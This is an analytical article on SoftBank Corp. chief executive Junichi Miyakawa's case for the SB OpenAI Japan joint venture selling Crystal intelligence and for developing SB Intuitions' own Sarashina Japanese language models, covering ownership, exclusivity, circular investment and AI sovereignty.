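# Junichi Miyakawa on SoftBank's Partnership with OpenAI and on Its Own Japanese AI Models

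## The companies, the joint venture and the product

Junichi Miyakawa is president and chief executive of SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecommunications and IT company. According to SoftBank's *Biography Junichi Miyakawa*, he took the post in April 2021 after mainly leading its technology unit since 2006. He aims to grow the core telecommunications business while expanding outside it.

AI is a large part of that expansion, and since February 2025 SoftBank Corp. has pursued it in two ways. With its parent company and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, it set up a joint venture to sell Japanese businesses an AI system called Crystal intelligence. Through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions, it also builds its own large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language). The two efforts can seem to conflict. At Miyakawa's earnings briefing on 10 February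 2025, a week after the OpenAI announcement, a questioner who had expected SoftBank Corp. to develop its models independently asked whether the work with OpenAI would now take over (*Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2024*, SoftBank, 2025).

### Two companies called SoftBank

Press reports often treat SoftBank Corp. and its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., as one company. SoftBank Corp. is an operating business with about 40 million telecommunications users, according to an interview with Miyakawa on SoftBank Group's website. Its group includes the LINE messaging app, Yahoo! JAPAN and the PayPay payment service. SoftBank Corp. (2025) reported revenue of about 3.4 trillion yen for the first half of fiscal year 2025 (its fiscal years run from April to March), 63% of it from outside telecommunications.

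SoftBank Group Corp., the parent of SoftBank Corp., is an investment company with a large stake in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son is its chairman and chief executive. In September 2026 it announced bonds worth about 1.76 trillion yen to finance a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*. Press coverage sometimes confuses the parent with SoftBank Corp., Miyakawa's telecommunications company. For example, Catherine Sbeglia Nin wrote in *SoftBank, OpenAI crystalize enterprise AI joint venture* that SoftBank Corp. was reportedly considering an investment of up to $25 billion in OpenAI.

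Son speaks for SoftBank Group, whose holdings gain or lose with OpenAI's value, while Miyakawa speaks for its subsidiary SoftBank Corp., which has to get the product working and find customers for it. When a caller asked in August 2025 how the rollout was going, Yoshimitsu Goto, the parent's finance chief, replied that SoftBank Corp. was negotiating with customers and was designing and developing the service with OpenAI (SoftBank Group, *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025). Miyakawa is still not a disinterested judge of OpenAI, because his company's parent has a stake in it.

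### The February 2025 announcement

The partners presented their plan in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, at an event for the Japanese companies they intended as customers, with the press attending. Miyakawa gave the opening remarks. Son, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, another SoftBank Group company, spoke after him. According to SoftBank Corp.'s account of the event (2025), Son said the executives in the room came from companies accounting for about half of Japan's GDP.

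SoftBank and OpenAI announced a product, then spelled "Cristal intelligence", and a joint venture, "SB OpenAI Japan", with exclusive rights to market it to major companies in Japan. According to the press release (SoftBank Group, 2025), SoftBank Group Corp. would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group, and SoftBank Corp. planned to automate more than 100 million of its own workflows. OpenAI would give SoftBank Group companies priority access in Japan to its newest models.

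In his statement for the release, Miyakawa described the deal as part of SoftBank Corp.'s existing programme to build what he calls next-generation social infrastructure, meaning AI data centres distributed across Japan and their computing platforms. He looked forward to seeing how the partnership could transform Japanese businesses, and said SoftBank Corp. would change how its clients manage and operate by helping them implement and use Cristal intelligence. In his account, OpenAI supplies the technology and SoftBank Corp. gets it running inside clients' businesses. Son made a broader claim that day, likening the gap between companies with and without such AI to the gap between countries with and without electricity.

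### Who owns the joint venture

OpenAI owns 50% of the joint venture, and C Holdings Corporation owns the other 50%. SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group Corp. established C Holdings and own 51% and 49% of it, respectively. SoftBank Corp. (2025) gave these figures in the press release for the launch. Through their stakes in C Holdings, SoftBank Corp. therefore has a 25.5% interest in the joint venture (0.51 × 0.50), and its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., has 24.5%.

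SoftBank Corp. was to consolidate the joint venture, although it had only about a quarter of the economic interest. Consolidation means that a company adds all of another company's revenue and costs to its own accounts, line by line, and then separates out the other owners' share of the profit. Under accounting rules, it depends on control, not the size of the stake. Crystal intelligence's results, good or bad, therefore appear in the accounts that Miyakawa answers for.

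OpenAI contributes research, technology and engineering support. SoftBank Corp. lends the joint venture sales staff and engineers, and brings its network of Japanese clients and its knowledge of how they work. Miyakawa told the February briefing that the joint venture would promote the "development and marketing" of the product. In its summary of the questions at that briefing, SoftBank Corp. compared the joint venture's function to a distributor's and added that it had negotiated with exclusive rights in mind. The comparison is fair in that the underlying technology comes from OpenAI, but it understates the work of fitting the system to each client.

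The joint venture launched on 5 November 2025 under a new name, SB OAI Japan GK (GK stands for *godo kaisha*, a Japanese form of limited liability company). "Cristal" had meanwhile become "Crystal". The change in spelling matters little, since SoftBank Corp. had already noted in its *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2024* (2025) that the name "Cristal intelligence" was provisional. The Japanese version of the February announcement, SoftBank Group's *OpenAIおよびソフトバンクグループが提携し、企業用最先端AIを開発・販売することに合意* (2025), gives the name in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words, where both spellings look the same, and adds the Latin spelling in brackets.

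### What Crystal intelligence was meant to be

Crystal intelligence was to consist of AI agents, systems that use a company's software and data to carry out tasks of several steps, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. On stage in Tokyo, Altman said he expected generic agents to be powerful already, but that a company might really want an agent with as much context, information and power as an employee. To get one, the company would have to connect the agent to all its systems, supply its knowledge base and open up its source code (the text of its programs). Altman added that this would take a lot of customisation for each company.

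The partners' own examples of the work included a financial report. Suppose a finance department has to report each month's results by division. With a chatbot, an employee exports the figures from the accounting system, pastes them in and asks for a summary. She then notices that one division's sales disagree with the sales database, finds out why, corrects the figures, asks for a new summary and copies it into the company's template. The chatbot writes the text, but she still has to do all the work in the company's systems herself.

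An agent of the kind Altman described would need only the instruction to start. It would fetch the month's entries from the accounting system, compare them with the sales database, check earlier reports for how the company treats returned goods, fill in the template and send the draft to the manager who approves it. If the sales figures disagreed because of a fault in the company's own software, the agent might be able to find the fault using its access to the source code. The employee would only have to set the task and judge the result.

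The access that makes such an agent useful also makes it hazardous, because an agent with permission to change records can enter a wrong figure in the books, where it does more harm than in a chatbot's answer. According to *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a third-party transcript of the November 2025 earnings briefing, Miyakawa said that connecting the product directly to the company's systems carried a risk and that SoftBank Corp. was preparing a separate environment for the purpose.

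At the February briefing, he had compared ChatGPT to Level 2 self-driving and Cristal intelligence to Level 4 (SoftBank Corp., 2025). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 4, the car drives itself without anyone ready to take over, though only in the conditions its makers designed it for. The comparison fits the financial report fairly well, but SoftBank Corp. was still waiting for the product. At a briefing on environmental, social and governance matters on 7 March 2025, an executive said that he had not yet used it and that a true AI agent would need further advances. The speaker was most likely Hironobu Tamba, then president of SB Intuitions, although SoftBank's *Q&A at ESG Briefing Session* (2025) lists four speakers and does not identify who gave each answer.

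The partners' description of the product changed between February and the launch in November. In February they promised an AI that would integrate a company's systems and data. Clients would train it further on their own data in a secure environment and eventually automate all of their tasks and workflows. The November release instead describes "a packaged enterprise AI solution" that combines OpenAI's latest products with tailored implementation, systems integration and local support. It leaves out further training on the client's data and the automation of every task. The November text suggests OpenAI's business products and a team of engineers to install them, rather than the new AI system suggested by the February text.

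This can be overstated. At the March briefing, SoftBank Corp. had already described the product as built around OpenAI's language model, and the customisation Altman spoke of amounts to implementation work. Agents also remained part of the plan. Son's statement for the launch described them collaborating and carrying out tasks autonomously, and Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025) described an agent-type technology that would collect information and prepare documents. In February 2026, the joint venture and SoftBank Corp. announced that they would use Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for connecting agents to a company's data and business systems, and would send engineers to work alongside each customer's staff (SoftBank Corp., 2026). This is fairly close to what Altman had sketched a year earlier.

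Neither the launch release nor the Frontier announcement repeats the offer to train the AI further on a client's own data. This matters to customers because their competitors can also buy OpenAI's products and hire engineers to connect them, but cannot buy a model trained on another company's records.

SB Intuitions develops SoftBank Corp.'s own models. Yoshihisa Ijiri has led the company since 20 February 2026, according to its *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026). Its Sarashina family of Japanese language models includes one with 460 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the smaller Sarashina mini, which SoftBank Corp. scheduled for release to business customers on 28 November 2025.

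### Which words are Miyakawa's

Most of the evidence for Miyakawa's views comes from SoftBank Corp. itself. Some of it is attributed to him by name, including his statements in press releases and the remarks that the company's news editors quote from his presentations. Although the company chose these passages, they are undoubtedly his.

The harder questions came from the audience at the earnings briefings, but the record of the answers is weaker. After each briefing, SoftBank Corp. publishes an edited summary titled "Main Q&A", which lists the speakers at the top but does not show who gave which answer. This is a choice, since its parent, SoftBank Group Corp., prints the respondent's name before each answer. In February and November 2025, the speakers were Miyakawa and Kazuhiko Fujihara, then the finance chief. SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) lists five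 speakers for the May 2026 briefing. For the August briefing, SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026) lists only Miyakawa and the new finance chief, Osamu Akiyama.

In the transcript of the November 2025 briefing, Miyakawa tells a reporter that SoftBank Corp. has received an alpha version of the product, an early prototype, and has just begun testing it, but that he has only glanced at it and has not used it. Later, another reporter asks for examples of what it can do. A speaker labeled "Unknown Executive" replies that OpenAI has told the company not to disclose details, then mentions that the product can generate workflows automatically. SoftBank's edited version, *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025), combines these exchanges into a single answer that keeps the prototype and the automatic workflows but omits Miyakawa's admission that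 he had not used the product and OpenAI's instruction not to disclose details.

The transcript can't replace the summary, though, because it is rough English from an interpreted event. At one point it gives the size of Sarashina mini as "JPY 70 billion parameters", mistakenly adding a currency to the parameter count. It is useful for checking who spoke and roughly what about, but unreliable for exact wording. An unsigned answer in the company's summaries is best taken as SoftBank Corp.'s position. Miyakawa, the chief executive, was one of the speakers at the briefing, but the wording may be his or the finance chief's.

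SoftBank Corp. held a session for investors on the evening of 5 November 2025. It began two hours after the main briefing and also covered what SoftBank Corp. would pay to use Crystal intelligence. SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025) lists Fujihara and three finance colleagues as the speakers, but not Miyakawa.

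## Miyakawa's case for partnering with OpenAI

Miyakawa told the earnings briefing of 10 February 2025 that many people had asked him to clarify SoftBank Corp.'s stance on AI since the OpenAI announcement a week earlier. SoftBank's news editors quote him as answering that the company aimed to be "the best at utilizing AI". Most of his case for OpenAI follows from this aim, which is different from aiming to build the best AI.

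### Why OpenAI, and why a joint venture

In its summary of the questions that day, SoftBank Corp. called itself an operating company that uses many firms' models to transform each client in the way that suits it. It already offered Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini, so it considered the joint venture with OpenAI "a natural and inevitable step". This is a good reason to sell OpenAI's products but a weaker one for a joint venture, since SoftBank Corp. could sell Gemini without owning a company with Google. Sharing in the joint venture's profits may even make it harder to choose the most suitable model for each client, because it gives SoftBank Corp. a reason to prefer OpenAI's. SoftBank Corp. also had several other arguments for the joint venture.

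One reason was the quality of OpenAI's products. SoftBank Corp. said at the briefing that no AI agents then surpassed OpenAI's. It offered no comparison with rivals, but the claim was plausible. On the day of the Tokyo event, OpenAI had released Deep Research, an agent that searches the internet and compiles a report with citations, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents*. OpenAI would have to keep improving its models to keep such a lead. Altman said on stage that in a few years people would look back at o3, the model behind Deep Research, and be amazed at how bad it was. The SoftBank companies' priority access to OpenAI's newest models helps only while those models remain among the best, and SoftBank Corp.'s policy of offering several companies' models is a hedge in case they don't.

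SoftBank Corp. also wanted access to OpenAI's staff. It said that OpenAI had somewhat over a thousand employees, that there was global competition for their time, and that it expected the partnership to give it priority. This is probably the strongest of the arguments, because a product that must be fitted to every client needs engineers who know the technology well, and they were scarce. SoftBank Corp. also gave OpenAI's limited staff as its reason for starting with large companies, although smaller firms and local governments had already enquired. The partnership did bring some of this help. In February 2026 Colin Jarvis, who leads the OpenAI engineers who work inside customers' organisations, said in a statement published by SoftBank Corp. that the two companies had deployed agent workflows together.

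### What the exclusive rights cover

SoftBank Corp. said at the February briefing that its exclusive rights applied only to Japan and that it was discussing expansion overseas. The press releases are less clear. SoftBank Group Corp. announced that the joint venture would market the product "exclusively to major companies in Japan", which could mean that no other seller may offer it to those companies or that the joint venture will sell only to them. SoftBank Corp.'s answer at the briefing supports the first reading.

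The rights cover Crystal intelligence, though, and OpenAI also sells its technology to Japanese businesses through other firms. In April 2025, two months after the briefing, the IT services company NTT DATA became OpenAI's first distributor in Japan. Its parent, NTT, competes with SoftBank Corp. in telecommunications. According to OpenAI's *NTT DATA*, the company resells ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and also designs AI agents for clients and builds AI into their critical operations. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* reported in June 2026 that NTT DATA is aiming for 100 billion yen in cumulative OpenAI-related sales by the end of fiscal year 2027.

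Two more large Japanese companies followed. Fujitsu (2026) announced in May that it would combine ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with its own engineers working inside clients' businesses, especially in manufacturing. In June, Hitachi and OpenAI agreed that engineers from both companies would use Codex to analyse and modernise old software, starting with financial institutions. OpenAI's engineers can therefore still work with SoftBank Corp.'s competitors, even though SoftBank Corp. has priority with them.

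A bank that wants agents to prepare its monthly results can't buy Crystal intelligence from NTT DATA, but it can buy ChatGPT Enterprise there and pay NTT DATA's engineers to build the agents and connect them to its ledgers. SoftBank Corp. also claimed no exclusive right to OpenAI's Frontier platform when it announced that Crystal intelligence would use it. Competitors can't sell what the joint venture makes itself, and the venture plans to offer its own groups of agents for Japanese business processes. The exclusive rights are therefore worth about as much as those agents.

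### OpenAI as a tenant

SoftBank Corp. was planning large AI data centres at Tomakomai in Hokkaido and at Sakai near Osaka, where it had decided to buy a Sharp factory for about 100 billion yen. If OpenAI needed a data centre in Japan, SoftBank Corp. expected to provide the land, buildings and electricity. Stargate, the American data-centre project that includes OpenAI and SoftBank Group Corp., would supply the chips. Miyakawa said SoftBank Corp. would lease the infrastructure to third parties such as OpenAI for usage fees.

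The argument depended on OpenAI wanting the space, but having a tenant has since become less important to SoftBank Corp.'s plan. In May 2026 the company explained that leasing buildings to big cloud companies that bring their own chips earns low gross margins, and that it would rather install the chips itself and sell computing as a cloud service. Asked in August which services it would run at the data centres, it listed security, help with clients' own AI models and AI for particular industries, and didn't mention OpenAI. The question was about SoftBank Corp.'s own services, so the answer doesn't rule out OpenAI as a tenant.

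### The driving analogy

Miyakawa's comparison of Cristal intelligence to a Level 4 car, which drives itself under set conditions, makes the product sound more finished than it could be. A carmaker works out once where its car can drive alone, and every car of that model benefits. An office agent has to deal with databases, approval rules and exceptions known only to a few long-serving employees, all of which differ from company to company. Somebody has to map these for each client, so each installation would have to reach Level 4 separately. An agent that can close the books unaided at one company may need constant supervision at another.

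The other half of the comparison, ChatGPT as Level 2 driver assistance, was already going out of date because Deep Research could carry out a long search without anyone guiding it. It lacked access to a company's own systems, so much of the gap Miyakawa described came down to connections and permissions. That suits SoftBank Corp., whose role in the venture is to make those connections, but NTT DATA and Fujitsu can make them too.

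Nine months later, Miyakawa still expected the services to "completely change" the speed of business, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Chases Actual Revenue With OpenAI in Corporate Japan* (2025). One feature the article describes is voice recognition, which would spare users some typing. That is closer to assisting users than to automating their work.

### The iPhone precedent

SoftBank Corp. would use the product throughout the company before selling it, which Miyakawa compared to its early use of the iPhone in the late 2000s. Before selling iPhones to businesses, he said, the company had its employees use iPhones and iPads, eliminated paperwork and digitised every application form, so it could then show clients what had changed. SoftBank Corp. credits this demonstration with "tremendous growth" in its enterprise business, but it gave no figures, and the iPhone also sold well to people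 who had not seen the demonstration.

iPhones and iPads are the same for every buyer, so a client who saw SoftBank's sales staff working from iPads could buy them too and expect much the same benefit. The hundredth client needed no more engineering than the first. Crystal intelligence, by contrast, has to fit each client. Suppose SoftBank Corp.'s agents learn to settle billing disputes using the company's customer database, its refund rules and help from staff who know which records are unreliable. A food wholesaler watching the demonstration would learn that agents can do such work at SoftBank Corp., but not what they could do with the wholesaler's own stock records or how much it would cost to find out.

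Some of the experience carries over. SoftBank Corp.'s engineers should learn which tasks suit agents, how to restrict an agent's permissions and how long an installation takes. Consultants sell this kind of knowledge, and in November 2025 SoftBank Corp. said it expected revenue from deployment consulting. It said it would take on clients one company at a time because each deployment needs resources. Unlike handset sales, a consulting business can grow only roughly as fast as it finds engineers.

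The precedent would fit better if much of the work proved reusable. Jarvis spoke of turning the workflows built with SoftBank Corp. into templates for the Japanese market, and month-end reports may well be similar enough across companies for that to work. But the "major advantage" Miyakawa expected from going first is smaller than it looked in February 2025, because competitors have adopted the same method. Fujitsu calls itself "Customer Zero" for OpenAI's technology and promises to share what it learns with clients, and NTT DATA has extended Codex to 9,000 of its employees.

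### "Everything to gain and nothing to lose"

SoftBank Group Corp. had pledged to spend $3 billion (about 450 billion yen) a year on OpenAI's products, and a questioner at the February briefing asked how much of that SoftBank Corp. would bear. The full amount would have equalled 45% of the 1 trillion yen in operating income that SoftBank Corp. was working towards. Miyakawa said that SoftBank Corp. would pay according to how much it used. According to SoftBank Corp.'s summary, the arrangement would also link returns to spending, so the company had "everything to gain and nothing to lose".

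Paying by use limits the losses, since a company can stop using agents it finds useless, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 invoices at 100 yen each. The bill is 1 million yen whether the checks save 5 million yen of staff time or the staff have to redo every one. SoftBank Corp. would have nothing to lose only if it paid for results, and it may have negotiated something like that. At the investor session on 5 November 2025, its finance executives said that costs would correlate with the outcomes achieved, but gave no details because the product was still in development. Someone would then have to decide how much an agent had saved, which is difficult even between unrelated companies. When the companies are related, the figure is also harder for outsiders to check.

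At the main briefing that day, SoftBank Corp. said that the terms had not changed. It said it would not undertake anything whose costs exceeded its benefits, so it expected no negative effect on its consolidated results. This is a statement of policy and does not clarify the contract. It isn't even clear who receives the money. In February the companies were discussing payment to the joint venture, but in November a questioner asked about SoftBank Corp.'s payments to SoftBank Group Corp., and the published answer didn't correct the premise.

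Besides usage fees, the partnership also required staff who could have been doing other work. SoftBank Corp. planned to assign around 1,000 of its own and other group companies' employees to the joint venture, and its engineers were preparing data and internal systems before there was a product to use.

OpenAI's half share also limits the possible gain. SoftBank Corp. has a 25.5% interest in the joint venture, so 10 billion yen of after-tax profit there would bring its shareholders 2.55 billion yen. In SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Investor Briefing for FY2025* (2026), the finance team listed the joint venture among the subsidiaries that have large outside owners and whose growth would raise operating income faster than net income.

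### Investor, customer and distributor

The main objection to the partnership is that it is circular. SoftBank companies invest in OpenAI, buy its product and distribute it, so their purchases are weak evidence that anyone else wants it. When the joint venture launched in November 2025, Bloomberg Law described it as an attempt to earn "real revenue" amid growing concern over very high valuations.

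The investment has grown since Miyakawa made his case. Seven weeks after the February briefing, SoftBank Group Corp. committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and by late December it owned about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) adds another $30 billion, for a total of $64.6 billion and a stake of about 13%. Rajiv Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (November 2026) reports that the last $10 billion of that has now been invested. At the end of September, before that payment, SoftBank Group Corp. valued its holding at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of about $45 billion. It has also borrowed $10 billion on terms that can require more cash collateral or early repayment if OpenAI's shares fall far enough. OpenAI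 has taken long leases on SoftBank-backed data centres in Texas and Ohio.

A stake of this size could make buying from OpenAI pay for itself on paper. If investors value OpenAI at 20 times its annual revenue, purchases of $3 billion a year would support $60 billion of its value, and 13% of that is $7.8 billion. An investor in this position has a reason to want its group to buy the software whether or not it helps the people who have to use it. If the investor then cites those purchases as proof that Japanese companies want AI agents, it is using its own spending as evidence.

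SoftBank Corp.'s reply that it pays only for what it uses is somewhat persuasive. Its parent company holds the OpenAI shares, so a rise in their value doesn't increase SoftBank Corp.'s profits, and SoftBank Corp.'s outside shareholders would lose if it overpaid. If the company does stop spending wherever costs exceed benefits, its spending is evidence that the product is useful to at least one large telecommunications company.

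But the reply covers only SoftBank Corp.'s share of the bill. SoftBank Corp. didn't say at either briefing whether SoftBank Group Corp. would still pay the other $2 billion if the group's companies used $1 billion worth of OpenAI's products in a year. It also didn't disclose the price or how it would measure the benefits, so an outsider can't check that the benefits exceed the costs. And a success inside SoftBank Corp. would be partly due to priority access, help from OpenAI's own engineers and a parent company with billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI. An ordinary client wouldn't have most of these advantages.

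NTT DATA, Fujitsu and Hitachi are somewhat better evidence of Japanese demand for OpenAI's technology, since they are building businesses on it without a parent that owns 13% of OpenAI. But they also make Miyakawa's exclusive rights less valuable. The evidence of demand for Crystal intelligence itself would be stronger if a company with no ties to SoftBank paid full price for it and then renewed.

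## Miyakawa's case for keeping SoftBank's own Japanese models

At the February 2025 briefing, SoftBank Corp. was asked whether OpenAI would now replace homegrown models as its focus, and it answered that it would pursue both. It would keep developing its own models while following a "multi-model strategy" of offering several companies' language models according to each customer's needs.

SoftBank Corp. could sell OpenAI's and Google's models without paying to train its own. Over the following year, it gave three reasons for building its own as well: its models had much to learn from OpenAI, some work doesn't need a model as capable as OpenAI's, and Japan's important information needs protection. All three come from unsigned answers, but Miyakawa has also argued for protecting Japanese data in statements under his own name.

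### Learning from OpenAI

In February 2025 SoftBank Corp. said it expected its models to have "a tremendous amount to learn from OpenAI", but didn't say how they would learn. The most direct way would be to train a Japanese model on an OpenAI model's answers to a large number of questions. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with it, and a general-purpose Japanese model sold to businesses would very likely count as a competitor. The joint venture's contract may be less restrictive, but the partners haven't published it.

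By working beside OpenAI's engineers, SoftBank Corp.'s engineers can still learn which tasks clients want done, how to test an agent and how to prepare a company's data. But this knowledge would be just as useful to a company that only sold other people's models. The argument therefore explains how Sarashina might improve without establishing why SoftBank Corp. needs it.

### A teacher and its student

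Hironobu Tamba, who headed SB Intuitions until February 2026, gave a better reason in a SoftBank interview titled *Sovereign AI as a growth driver*. SB Intuitions first trains a very large "teacher" model, the 460-billion-parameter Sarashina, which holds a lot of knowledge but is slow and expensive to run. The teacher then generates training data, such as answers to thousands of typical office questions, and engineers use it to train a smaller "student", the 70-billion-parameter Sarashina mini. This is called distillation. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the teacher's parameters take up 920 gigabytes of memory and the student's take up 140.

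Good student models need a good teacher model, and Tamba argued that a company relying on a foreign teacher could suddenly lose its freedom to develop if licences or regulations changed. OpenAI's ban on training competitors is this kind of restriction. Tamba's argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the hope of learning from OpenAI, because the less SB Intuitions is allowed to take from OpenAI's models, the more it needs a teacher of its own.

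Tamba also planned to use the student model to help build the next teacher. He would combine several 70-billion-parameter models, each with its own expertise, and train the combination further, on the way to a model with about a trillion parameters, for which he gave no date. SB Intuitions had some experience with large combined designs. In November 2024 it released a 400-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" model, in which only some parts work on any given piece of text (SB Intuitions, 2024). In February 2025 SoftBank Corp. said that its planned data centres at Tomakomai and Sakai would be sufficient for a trillion-parameter model.

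SoftBank Corp. began testing Sarashina mini on about 20,000 of its employees in June 2025 (SoftBank Corp., 2025). They were demanding testers because they already used ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, and Tamba admitted that their first feedback was "tough". SB Intuitions then updated the model almost every week. Tamba said satisfaction had steadily improved, but he gave no figures. On 28 November the company began selling access through an API, which lets a client's software send text to the model and use its replies.

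### Dividing the work

By the November 2025 briefing, SoftBank Corp. had a second reason for keeping its own models. It said there that it would use models such as OpenAI's for advanced tasks that call for "academic-level intelligence". Jobs such as handling call-centre inquiries don't necessarily need that much capability, so a different model could do them.

Tamba had instead based the choice of model on how sensitive the information is. In his view, foreign models are fine for summarising general material, and Sarashina matters more as the work becomes more confidential. His rule and the November rule often agree, but they conflict when a question is both difficult and secret. If a drug company's lawyer asks whether an unpublished trial result affects a patent application, the question would go to OpenAI under the November rule because it is difficult, but to Sarashina under Tamba's because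 it is secret. SB Intuitions' answer is to make Sarashina expert in particular fields. It was developing a pharmaceutical industry model with Chugai Pharmaceutical and had begun joint research on a finance model with Mizuho Financial Group.

The bigger weakness in the November argument is that it applies to small models in general, and foreign companies make those too. Some are open models, which anyone can download for free and run. In 2025 Swallow LLM, a Japanese project that builds and tests language models, compared models on Japanese tasks. The best open model was a version of the Chinese Qwen3. OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, came sixth overall, just below GPT-4.1. A company that wants a cheap model to answer questions about phone bills in Japanese could start with either open model.

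Sarashina might still be better at the job. Tamba said it understands Japanese nuance, legal language and business customs, and that what an AI should refuse to say differs from country to country. These claims are reasonable, but there is little public evidence for them. The 400-billion-parameter model came top in several Japanese tests in 2024, but SB Intuitions ran the tests itself. A July 2026 notice to students mentioned the recent release of a Sarashina3 series without giving any scores (SB Intuitions, 2026).

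### Sierra takes the calls

According to the API announcement of November 2025, SoftBank Corp. wanted to improve Sarashina mini for uses including automated call-centre response. Eight months later, the company became the exclusive Japanese partner of Sierra, an American company whose AI agents handle customer service. It was already using Sierra's agents for LINEMO, its online-only mobile brand (SoftBank Corp., 2026). The share of inquiries resolved rose to 97%, from 83% with LINEMO's existing support service, and customer satisfaction rose from 74% to 93%. SoftBank Corp. plans to evaluate Sierra for its two larger mobile brands as well.

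In July 2026, Miyakawa presented the deal at SoftBank World, the company's event for business customers. SoftBank's *Rebuilding Systems for the AI Era* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent took a question about Wi-Fi fees, verified the caller's identity, checked the contract, recommended a more suitable plan and sent a text message with a link to complete the change.

The pilot doesn't prove that Sarashina would have done worse. SoftBank Corp. compared Sierra with LINEMO's existing service, and it didn't publish the number of inquiries or the length of the trial. Sierra also sells a platform with tools for building and improving agents, while the Sarashina API supplies only a model. But SoftBank Corp.'s subsidiary Gen-AX had developed a product closer to Sierra's, an AI called X-Ghost that answers calls by voice, and SoftBank Corp. (2025) reported that a credit card company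 was trying a pilot version. The group has also invested in Sierra through SoftBank Vision Fund 2, one of the parent's investment funds, according to Sierra's *Aspiring to omotenashi*.

Choosing Sierra fits the multi-model strategy, because a company that promises each customer the most suitable system should sometimes choose another company's. But it considerably weakens the case for the division of work, because SoftBank Corp. had used call centres as its example of work that didn't need a leading foreign model, and then chose a foreign company's agents for its own call centres.

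### What sovereignty adds

At the February 2026 briefing, someone asked how the company's cloud business and the joint venture with OpenAI would work together. They have different positions, according to SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026). SoftBank Corp. is building a sovereign cloud and sovereign AI data centres, meaning computing services under domestic control, to protect Japan's important information. OpenAI is a global company working towards artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence.

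Tamba had divided sovereignty into parts. Data sovereignty means keeping customers' data in Japanese data centres, operational sovereignty means having Japanese operators run them, and technological sovereignty means developing the model oneself and controlling what it learns from. He added that the rules should rest on Japanese law. He gave the example of a factory whose production line depends on a foreign AI. The line could stop if a change in foreign law or international affairs suddenly restricted the AI's use.

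SoftBank Corp.'s sovereign cloud, Cloud PF Type A, provides the first two. It opened in the company's eastern Japan data centres in April 2026, and SoftBank Corp. manages it and keeps control of the data. At the end of June the company added services that use Sarashina, as reported in クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」で国産生成AI「Sarashina」を提供* (2026), with western Japan due to follow in October. The cloud runs on Oracle Alloy, a platform from the American company Oracle, and SoftBank Corp. (2026) says it can deliver more than 200 of Oracle's services through the platform. SoftBank Corp. has not hidden this reliance on American software, and in November 2025 it described technological sovereignty as something it still aspired to.

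Foreign companies can keep data in Japan too. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in the country and a collaboration with SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, another Japanese provider. The two companies offer computing through Microsoft's Azure cloud while the data stays in Japan. Miyakawa said in Microsoft's announcement that this would make AI safe to use even for highly confidential work and for data that has to stay under Japanese control. SoftBank Corp. later said the reason for the deal was worries about sending data across borders. Microsoft said the computing was partly meant for training Japanese models, so the collaboration may help Sarashina's successors as well as its competitors.

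OpenAI's models are also hosted in Japan. AI News NQ Analysis' *Polimill's Generative AI "QommonsAI" for Public Sector Adopts Azure OpenAI* (2026) reports that Polimill, which makes an AI service for local government, would run GPT-5.4 from Azure's Japanese region for about 800 municipalities. Local governments are among the customers SoftBank Corp. planned to serve with Sarashina on its sovereign cloud. If they only need to keep their data in Japan, they can do so with GPT-5.4, which is a stronger model.

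Location doesn't stop OpenAI or Microsoft from withdrawing the service. Open models partly solve that problem. A company that has downloaded gpt-oss-120b can run it on its own machines, and OpenAI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Tamba's factory could keep its line running on such a copy whatever happened abroad.

Japanese developers can also build on open models instead of starting from scratch. On 25 November 2026 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a 30-billion-parameter model made by further training an open model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) reports that the new model had a higher average score across 25 tests than an Nvidia model four times its size. Sakana AI plans to let clients install it on their own machines. The model improved much less on questions it had to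 answer from its own knowledge, which is perhaps where training on Japanese text from the beginning would help most.

The case for a fully homegrown model therefore rests on the need to replace older models. A downloaded model can't be taken away, but after two years it is far behind newer ones. If foreign developers stopped publishing new models, Japan would need people and computers able to train a replacement. The government takes a similar view. A policy text from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines AI sovereignty as autonomy, the ability to substitute one system for another, and resistance to being cut off.

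However, a substitute has to be good enough to use. In February 2026 SoftBank Corp. conceded that Japan's homegrown foundation models (large models on which others are built) "lack competitiveness compared to overseas models" and said it was necessary to regain ground. It was speaking of Japanese models in general, but it had trained one of the largest. It proposed using the large amount of important Japanese data that isn't on the web to close the gap. This is plausible for data such as a factory's maintenance records or a bank's credit files, which foreign developers can't collect, but it helps less with general reasoning.

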